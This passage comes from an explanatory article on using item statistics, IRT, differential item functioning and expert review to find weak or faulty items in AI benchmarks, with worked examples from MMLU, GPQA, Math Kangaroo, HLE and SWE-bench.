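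The average item-rest correlation across all items in the table is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of difficulty as MMLU, its average would be about 0.33. More than half of the gap therefore comes from MMLU-Pro having fewer items very hard for the models tested. The rest may reflect better items, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it could also reflect the different groups of models.

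For each of three MMLU items, they also sorted the 66 models into six groups of 11 by their scores on the other items and plotted the share of each group that solved the item. Item 496 has an item-rest correlation of 0.84, and its curve rises from the weakest group to the strongest. Items 55 and 374 have correlations near or below zero, and their curves dip for some of the stronger groups.

The curve for item 496 is strong evidence that the item separates these models. The evidence against items 55 and 374 is weaker. Each point on a curve comes from 11 models and can have a standard error of up to 0.15, so one dip means little. With 66 models, any correlation between about -0.24 and 0.24 is also compatible with no relationship. Both items need rereading, but the statistics don't prove that they are faulty.

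### The stability check with 122 models

To see how much these statistics depend on the choice of models, the researchers extended the MMLU-Pro matrix from 72 to 122 models. They drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models, with replacement, and recalculated both statistics for each sample. On average, the new difficulty indices correlated at 0.99 with the original ones, and the new item-rest correlations at 0.97. Leaving out one developer's models at a time changed the results even less, with average correlations above 0.99 for both statistics.

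The order of the 1,000 items is therefore stable, but each item's values are less certain. In the random samples, the 90% intervals had an average width of 0.17 for p and 0.23 for the item-rest correlation, so an item with an estimated correlation of 0.10 could easily have a true value of 0 or 0.20.

Some of the stability also comes from overlap between the samples. Removing all 27 models from Qwen, the largest group, still leaves the same 95 other models. The check also varies only the mix of models within one period, so it can't show how the statistics would change with the next generation of models.

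### Which benchmarks separate models least

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, compared 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items in total, using the answers of 12 models. Instead of D, they estimated the discrimination a from item response theory. Their formula adds a ceiling, d, to the one given earlier:

P = c + (d - c) / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

The ceiling is the highest chance of success a model can have, however able it is. The table shows averages for five of the benchmarks.

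| Benchmark | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Ceiling (d) | Slope at the best model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.58 | -0.24 | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.53 | -0.79 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| MMLU | 1.20 | -0.84 | 0.89 | 0.007 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.014 |

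GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA discriminate least of the 11 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the many very hard items in these two benchmarks, since very easy and very hard items tended to discriminate poorly. They also take the items' low ceilings as a sign of vague or flawed questions. That is hard to establish with 12 models, because an item that all of them fail could have a low ceiling or just be too difficult for them.

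The last column shows how fast the chance of success is still rising with ability at the level of the best model tested. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond have the highest values. These two benchmarks are the worst at separating models in general, but the best at distinguishing the top model from a better one. A low average discrimination is therefore a poor reason to drop a benchmark meant for the strongest models.

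The choice of models also affects which items look useful. The researchers included four weak models among the 12 because strong models would solve most items, which would hide differences between benchmarks. The variance of the models' scores was 0.04 on all the items and 0.18 on the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination. Without the weak models, the variance on those 1,000 items fell to zero, because the items separated weak models from strong ones but hardly distinguished the strong models from each other.

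Selecting items by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an item locates a model's ability, worked much better. Ranking the strong models on the selected items gave a Kendall's tau of 0.90 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 using all items. But the comparison included only seven models, with 20 of 21 pairs in the same order, so the result needs repeating with more models.

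### Flagging faulty items

A matrix of model answers can also help reviewers decide which items to check first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. They assume that this average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability. They also assume that, among models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another. It follows that success on any two items should never have a negative correlation, and that every item should have a positive correlation with the total. They use three statistics to find items that break these rules:

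- The average tetrachoric correlation compares an item with each of the others. For each pair, it estimates the correlation between two continuous abilities that are assumed to lie behind the right and wrong answers.
- The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation resembles the item-rest correlation but leaves the item in the total, which makes little difference on a long benchmark.

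The invented table shows how the tetrachoric correlation gets its sign. No model gets a point on both the seating item and the price item, three get one only on the seating item, three only on the price item, and four on neither. The correlation has the same sign as (both right × both wrong) - (only the first right × only the second right), which is 0 × 4 - 3 × 3 = -9. Identifying the faulty item takes more than this one negative value. Each item's average correlation with all the others is usually enough, because the price item will correlate negatively with most of them, while the seating item will do so mainly with the price item. The zero count makes the size of the correlation unreliable, since one model that got both points could change it a lot.

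Truong and colleagues tested the statistics on 90 models' answers to 997 GSM8K items, 88 of which earlier reviewers had judged invalid. All three statistics found the invalid items faster than two simpler methods, one of which looked only at how much the models' results varied. But each statistic missed some invalid items that another caught.

The researchers then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed them. The experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on the benchmark with the best result, and in fewer on each of the other eight. The paper reports precision of "up to 84%", but a Stanford HAI news article, *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, gives 84% as the precision across all nine.

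To judge such a figure, we need to compare it with the number of invalid items in a random sample. By the earlier reviewers' count, 50 random GSM8K items would include about four invalid ones. But Truong and colleagues also count grading errors, such as an automatic scorer that rejects "$7.00" when the key is "7". They checked the first 100 GSM8K items by this broader standard and found about 30 invalid, so a random 50 would include about 15. Flagging can still save reviewers time, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

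The rates for different benchmarks aren't directly comparable either. Fifty items are 18% of MMLU's high school mathematics items but less than 1% of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 5,693 items.

A negative correlation, like a low D, can also mean that a sound item tests a different skill from most of the benchmark. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the remedy is again to analyze each skill separately.

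Readers can try the method on the released matrices, which cover 21,905 items and 180 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page.

### Too few models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied Kelley's 27% rule to models in *Learning More from Less*, a paper on benchmark compression, which means choosing a few items that predict a model's score on the whole benchmark. They used D only to describe the items, not to choose them. They had 101 models for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 6,511 reasoning items. Taking 27% of 101 and rounding down gave 27 models per group, so one model's answer changes D by 1/27, or about 0.04.

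With 12 models, the same rule puts only three in each group, so D can take only seven values, from -1 to 1 in steps of one third. If every model has a 50% chance of solving an item, its true D is zero, but chance will give it a D of -0.33 or lower about a third of the time. A good item can also look useless. If strong models solve it 77% of the time and weak ones 23% of the time, its D will be zero or negative about one time in seven.

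The item-rest correlation uses all 12 models, but it is still limited to the information in the matrix. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 different patterns, so many of the 41,871 items in Zhou and colleagues' study must share a pattern with others. Nothing in the answers distinguishes these items, yet the researchers estimated four values for each one. The estimates were fairly stable when the researchers trained on part of the items, but they kept the same 12 models, so this doesn't show how stable the estimates would be with 12 others.

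Zhang and colleagues tested how well an older compression method, which groups items by their patterns of right and wrong answers, works with few models. The method's predicted ranking of other models had an average correlation with the real ranking of 0.64 when it used answers from five models and 0.86 when it used answers from 20.

Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Even with 60 models, each 27% group has only 16, so D for an item of medium difficulty has a standard error of up to 0.18. The item-rest correlation is therefore better for flagging items.

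### Models that resemble one another

These standard errors assume that models fail independently, but many models share training data, and some are modified versions of others. They often make the same mistakes, so a second model from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one. If a matrix has n models in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that would estimate p equally well:

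effective number = n / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)

If 60 models come from ten families of six, and answers from models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is 60 / 3.5, or about 17. For an item with p = 0.65, the standard error of p is then 0.12, compared with 0.06 if all 60 models were independent.

The MMLU-Pro stability check provides real data for a rough estimate of how many independent models the 122 models are equivalent to. Random samples of 72 models gave p an average standard error of 0.052, which implies about 0.040 for 122 models if they are independent. Leaving out whole developers gave 0.072. By that comparison, the 122 models estimate p only about as precisely as 40 independent ones would. The researchers warn that the 0.072 figure is a descriptive summary, so the estimate could be well off.

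A matrix built from a single developer's models is even riskier. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests whether models can find bugs in open-source software, bases its difficulty coefficients on three models, all from Anthropic. A challenge may look hard only because the three models share a weakness. The builders plan to recalculate the coefficients with a wider range of models.

The distortion from using a single model family seems to depend on the family. Zhang and colleagues predicted model rankings from 30 items, using ten source models at a time. The correlation between predicted and real rankings was 0.87 with a varied group of source models, 0.85 when all ten came from the Qwen and Ovis families, and 0.69 when they came from Llama and InternVL. Their method also uses the models' internal activity, so the size of the drop may not apply to p and D.

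### Results that expire, and wrong keys that disappear

As models improve, p rises and D usually shrinks. In the earlier example from item response theory, an item with a = 1 and b = 0 has D = 0.54 when the weak and strong groups have abilities of -1.2 and 1.2. If both groups improve by 3 units, their success rates become 0.86 and 0.99, and D drops to 0.13. By Ebel's cut-offs, the same item has gone from very good to poor. A published p or D is therefore of little use without a list of the models used to compute it.

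The same process can hide a wrong key. In the invented table, only weak models fall for the trap in the price item and so match its wrong key, which gives the item a D of -0.67 and gets it flagged. If all the models in the next version of the table choose the correct answer, "lower", none will match the key, so the item will have p = 0, D = 0 and an undefined item-rest correlation. A seating puzzle that is too hard for every model has the same values, although nothing is wrong with it.

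An item that every model fails may well be sound. No model in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* found a bug in 13 of the 77 challenges, even though the builders had confirmed that each one contains a vulnerability.

An item with a wrong answer key can even have a positive D. If the item and its key are in widely used training data, and stronger models remember more of that data, the stronger models will match the wrong key more often than weaker ones do. No statistic based only on whether answers were marked right or wrong would then raise suspicion.

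Keeping some older and weaker models in the matrix helps detect wrong keys that only strong models' answers contradict. Truong and colleagues found that flags became more accurate as they added newer and larger models to the existing ones, and they recommend updating the list of models every three months. If an analyst replaces the old models instead of adding to them, a wrong key may no longer produce the negative D that would have exposed it.

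## Finding out why an item is hard

Statistics can show that an item is unusual, but to find out why, someone has to examine the item and the answers to it. If both people and models have taken the test, the table below suggests where to start. "High" means well above half, and D counts as positive only if it is clearly above zero given its standard error.

| People's p | People's D | Model accuracy | Likeliest explanations | Next check |
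|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | High | Sound, easy item | None |
| High | Positive | Low | The model misreads a picture, answers in the wrong format or lacks the skill | Read the model's answers |
| High | Zero or negative | High | So few people fail that D can't be large | None, unless D is clearly negative |
| High | Zero or negative | Low | Most people make a mistake that matches a wrong key | Solve the item without the key |
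| Low | Positive | High | What makes the item hard for people doesn't affect the model, or the model has seen the item before | Change the numbers and retest |
| Low | Positive | Low | Sound, hard item | See whether the model fails at the intended step |
| Low | Zero or negative | High | A trap catches even strong examinees, or the model has memorized a wrong key | Solve the item without the key |
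| Low | Zero or negative | Low | Wrong key, missing information, or an item too hard for everyone | Solve the item without the key |

The row an item belongs in can depend on who took the test. The invented price item with the wrong key would be in the fourth row if most people fell for its trap, and in the last row if most chose the correct answer, "lower".

### From checking the key to retesting

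The first step is to check the answer key, because a wrong key makes the other results meaningless. Someone who knows the subject should solve the item without seeing the key, and a second person should do the same if the first person's answer differs from it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) organized a check of this kind in *HLE-Verified* for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. Reviewers judged the question, answer and reference solution separately, and could mark each as uncertain.

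One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to give the share of drafts that should be accepted if the two models were identical. The answer key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could still defend the original key unless the question includes an instruction to ignore rounding, so correcting a key sometimes means rewording the question.

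The next step is to read the item for ambiguity and missing information. A chemistry question in HLE gave the wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions. In a programming benchmark, automatic tests replace the answer key, and they can require something that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so a programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

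If the key and the wording are sound, the wrong options a model chooses can show what kind of mistake it makes. Suppose a model fails a five-option item in all ten runs. If its answers are spread over the four wrong options, it is probably guessing. If eight or more are the same wrong option, guessing is unlikely, because random picks among the four wrong options would produce that result only about once in 600 times. If many people also chose that option, they and the model may have made the same mistake. If hardly anyone did, the model may have misread something that people read correctly. Shuffling the options and running the model again shows whether it is choosing an answer or just a position on the list.

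Reading the model's full answers can narrow this down further. It also reveals refusals and correct answers that the scorer didn't recognize. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* prints two wrong answers to a third-grade puzzle in which four pieces fit together to show a calculation. GPT-4o listed the pieces as 3, 2, 1 and a plus sign, while Gemini-Pro described the calculation 18 + 6. The pieces GPT-4o listed can make 15, 24 or 33, which are all among the answer options, so GPT-4o probably recognized the pieces but couldn't fit them together, while Gemini-Pro misread them.

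A model's explanation isn't always an accurate account of how it reached its answer, so the last step is to change one feature of the item and test the model again.

| Suspected cause | Change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the picture | Replace the picture with a description | Accuracy rises |
| The model has memorized the answer | Change the numbers and update the key | Accuracy falls |
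| The item needs too many steps | Seat five guests instead of ten | Accuracy rises |
| The prompt prevents reasoning | Let the model work through the item first | Accuracy rises |

The prompt can greatly affect how hard an item appears. In the Math Kangaroo study, telling GPT-4o to answer without any explanation lowered its accuracy on number problems from 49.5% to 17.6%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Anyone who had used only that prompt might have concluded that the problems themselves were too hard for the model.

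One changed item proves little, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time by luck. It is better to change many items in the same way and compare each with its original. Suppose a model solves 21 of 60 picture problems, and 36 when a description replaces the picture. It solves 16 problems in both versions, 5 only with the picture and 20 only with the description. If the change made no difference, the 25 problems with different results would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The descriptions must not do any of the reasoning, though. For example, telling the model which puzzle pieces touch would make the puzzle easier to solve as well as easier to read.

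### Pictures and text in Math Kangaroo

In both Math Kangaroo datasets, models do much better on text-only problems than on problems with pictures, but children don't. The table shows accuracy in the US data on picture problems before the slash and on text-only problems after it. The children's figures are for the older grade in each pair.

| Grades | Problems with pictures | Children | GPT-4o | Gemini-Pro |
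|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 68% / 65% | 36% / 92% | 21% / 69% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 70% / 71% | 30% / 72% | 20% / 72% |
| 5–6 | 83% | 66% / 65% | 31% / 58% | 22% / 42% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 65% / 64% | 38% / 62% | 22% / 47% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 71% / 67% | 32% / 56% | 22% / 58% |
| 11–12 | 49% | 65% / 66% | 33% / 66% | 21% / 61% |

*M3Kang* found that every model that could beat random guessing did worse on picture problems than on text-only ones, at all eight levels. Catalan students did better on the picture problems, so those problems aren't simply harder.

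Younger children's exams have more pictures, which can make a model look worse on exams that should be easier. Gemini-Pro's overall accuracy was 26% in grades 1 and 2 and 41% in grades 11 and 12, so it seems to improve as the mathematics gets more advanced. But it solved 20.6% of the picture problems in both exams, about what guessing would produce, and its accuracy on text-only problems fell from 69% to 61%. The overall score is an average of the two, weighted by the share of each type of problem:

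Grades 1–2: 0.89 × 20.6% + 0.11 × 69.2% = 26%

Grades 11–12: 0.49 × 20.6% + 0.51 × 61.0% = 41%

All of the apparent improvement comes from the larger share of text-only problems. GPT-4o shows the same reversal. If the youngest children's exam had the same mix of problems as the oldest children's, GPT-4o would have scored about 65% on it instead of 42%. That is well above the 50% it scored on the oldest children's exam. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 13 text-only problems.

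The mix of problems doesn't explain everything. A twelfth-grade problem requires more mathematics than a first-grade one, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on picture problems hardly changed between those grades. In the Catalan data, most models did better on picture problems at higher levels. *M3Kang* reports that solving the lower-level problems mostly depends on seeing what is in the picture, while at higher levels the text often contains the same information, so a model may not need to look at the picture. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading the problems, not on an experiment. Running the models again without the pictures would test it. If the explanation is right, accuracy should drop much less at the higher levels.

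Subject matter is another possible cause, since geometry accounts for 55% of the picture problems in *M3Kang* but only 11% of the text-only ones. But models also did worse on picture problems than on text-only ones when the comparison was limited to geometry or to logic, so subject can't explain the whole gap. Neither study shows how much of the rest comes from failing to see the picture and how much from failing to reason about it.

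### Differential item functioning

The gap between children and models on one item can also be misleading, because a group that is weaker overall will do worse on most items. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis avoids this by comparing children and models that have the same score on the rest of the test.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute applied the method to chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026). They used a standard statistical model called logistic regression:

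ln(P / (1 - P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a correct answer, and R is the respondent's score on the other items. G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the group makes no difference. A nonzero β₂ shifts the chatbots' chances up or down, and a nonzero β₃ makes the size of the shift depend on the score. For example, suppose β₂ is -1.5 and β₃ is zero. If a student with a certain score has a 70% chance of solving the item, a chatbot with the same score has a 34% chance.

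The researchers gave a 22-item chemistry test to 931 high school students and ran six chatbots on it 20 times each. Students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%, but the method flagged ten items. Two chemistry experts then studied these items and described what eight of them required.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the item requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting diagrams of dissolved particles |
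| 7 | 97% | 67% | Interpreting diagrams of dissolved particles |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | A calculation from gas volume to mass |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Comparing gas volumes, building on item 14 |
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Knowing that dissolved salt separates into ions |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Following a concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of mass to a whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Identifying which substance loses electrons |

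The experts concluded that chatbots avoid some common misconceptions and do well when clear rules apply, but have trouble with pictures, subtle wording and long calculations. The conclusion about pictures fits the Math Kangaroo results. Long calculations are a less convincing explanation, because item 16 also takes several steps and chatbots did far better on it than students. The chatbots got the whole test as a PDF and were told to return a list of final answers, so some of them, especially the older ones, may have failed items 14 and 15 because they didn't write out the steps. A good next test would be to give them the gas problems one at a time and ask for full solutions. The experts also knew which group each item favored before they read it, and they didn't examine any unflagged items for comparison.

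To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The analysis flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in at least eight of these repeats, and all three had item-rest correlations of 0.11 or below. The researchers therefore recommend using the method only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20, which excludes item 5, one of the original ten. The real false-alarm rate is probably higher than the rate in this check, because the random students answered independently, while 20 runs of one chatbot often repeat the same mistakes.

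The researchers also tried an older method called Mantel–Haenszel, which sorts respondents into score bands and compares the groups' odds of success within each band. On the chemistry test and a university entrance exam, it gave the opposite direction for all 20 items that logistic regression flagged. Such a consistent reversal looks like a sign error. The raw scores agree with logistic regression. For example, Mantel–Haenszel labels item 22 as favoring chatbots, but 66% of students and only 24% of chatbots solved it.

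Even a correct DIF result is relative to the rest of the test. If a chatbot misreads most of the pictures in an exam, its total score falls and it is matched with weaker students. The text-only items then look unusually easy for it, but only because of the matching. To test whether pictures cause trouble, it is safer to match on text-only items.

### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

Total scores are no help if the whole test may be faulty. Items can instead be checked by comparing groups whose knowledge is established in some other way, such as the experts and novices Ebel proposed. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, did this on a large scale. It gave each question to two experts in its field and three skilled non-experts, who had experience in other sciences and could search the web freely.

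Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%, according to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex. Guessing would give 25%. The 31-percentage-point difference is a discrimination index that compares known groups instead of top and bottom scorers. It shows that the questions usually require knowledge that a capable person can't easily find online. After discounting experts' clear mistakes, the builders put expert agreement with the answer key at 74%, so up to about a quarter of the original questions could have been faulty.

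GPQA Diamond is a stricter subset of 198 questions. For each question, both experts had to match the key, or one had to match it while the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to be wrong. The expert condition protects well against wrong keys, because two experts who were only guessing would both match the key once in 16 times. The non-expert condition is much weaker, since a question would meet it 84% of the time if three non-experts guessed at random.

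Experts' accuracy on Diamond was 81.3%. Each question had two experts, so one of them was wrong on about 37% of the questions. The 81.3% isn't a fair measure of how well experts would do on the set, because the builders used these same answers to choose the questions. A fair measure would need answers from new experts.

The forecasting institute Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. In September 2026, the top model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) scored 95.45%, with 189 answers right and 9 wrong. If 16 questions are invalid, the model matched the answer key on at least 7 of them. It may have been lucky, seen the answers in training or inferred which answer the question writer intended. The 8% estimate may also be too high, or some of the flawed questions may still have an answer that a good solver can identify. Vals AI no longer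 runs the test on new models because scores are so high.

### Why the hardest items are often faulty

HLE's builders made sure its questions were difficult by rejecting any that a leading model answered correctly, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). This removes easy questions, but it keeps almost every question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly doesn't match the key.

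Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and a filter removes every question where a model's answer matches the key. If the model never matches a wrong key, all 50 of those questions remain. A better model removes more of the sound questions, so questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of what is left.

| Sound questions that the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
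|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

If e is the share of submitted questions that are faulty and a is the share of sound ones that the model solves, the rule is:

faulty share = e / (e + (1 - e)(1 - a))

The question writers are equally careful in every row of the table, but the final benchmark gets worse as the filter improves. The same thing happens when an analyst picks out the items in an existing benchmark that models fail. In ImageNet, for example, wrong labels were far more common among the images that every classifier failed on.

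HLE's repaired questions can be used to estimate how much such errors matter. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the reference solution, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. The published results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the text-only items whose question or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only items. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only items. The results for most of the other models give nearly the same figure.

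| GPT-5.2's accuracy | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a changed question or answer | 14% | 52% |
| Other text-only items (calculated) | 40% | 40% |

GPT-5.2 did better on the repaired items than on the others, as we would expect if the selection rule had let in some fairly easy questions with wrong keys. But the validity of many of the other items is uncertain, so some of their keys may be wrong too, and the gap may be smaller than it looks. The reviewers also used models' answers to find suspicious items and suggest repairs, which could have moved some keys closer to the answers models tend to give. Some of the 38-point gain may therefore not be due to removing errors.

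OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, choosing tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, and in 26 they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Three experts had already reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024, so reviewing a whole benchmark can miss faults that reviewers find when they focus on the tasks a model fails.

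The 59.4% applies only to tasks that the model often failed. If the other 362 tasks were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%, and a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so little room was left for real improvement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it had seen some of the solutions in training. In one case, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out, and correctly connected it with a later version of the software.

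OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

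Some of these faults make a task easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This helps explain how the best models could reach 80.3% on a benchmark in which about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit of only the failed tasks would miss most faults of this kind, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the tasks that models solve.
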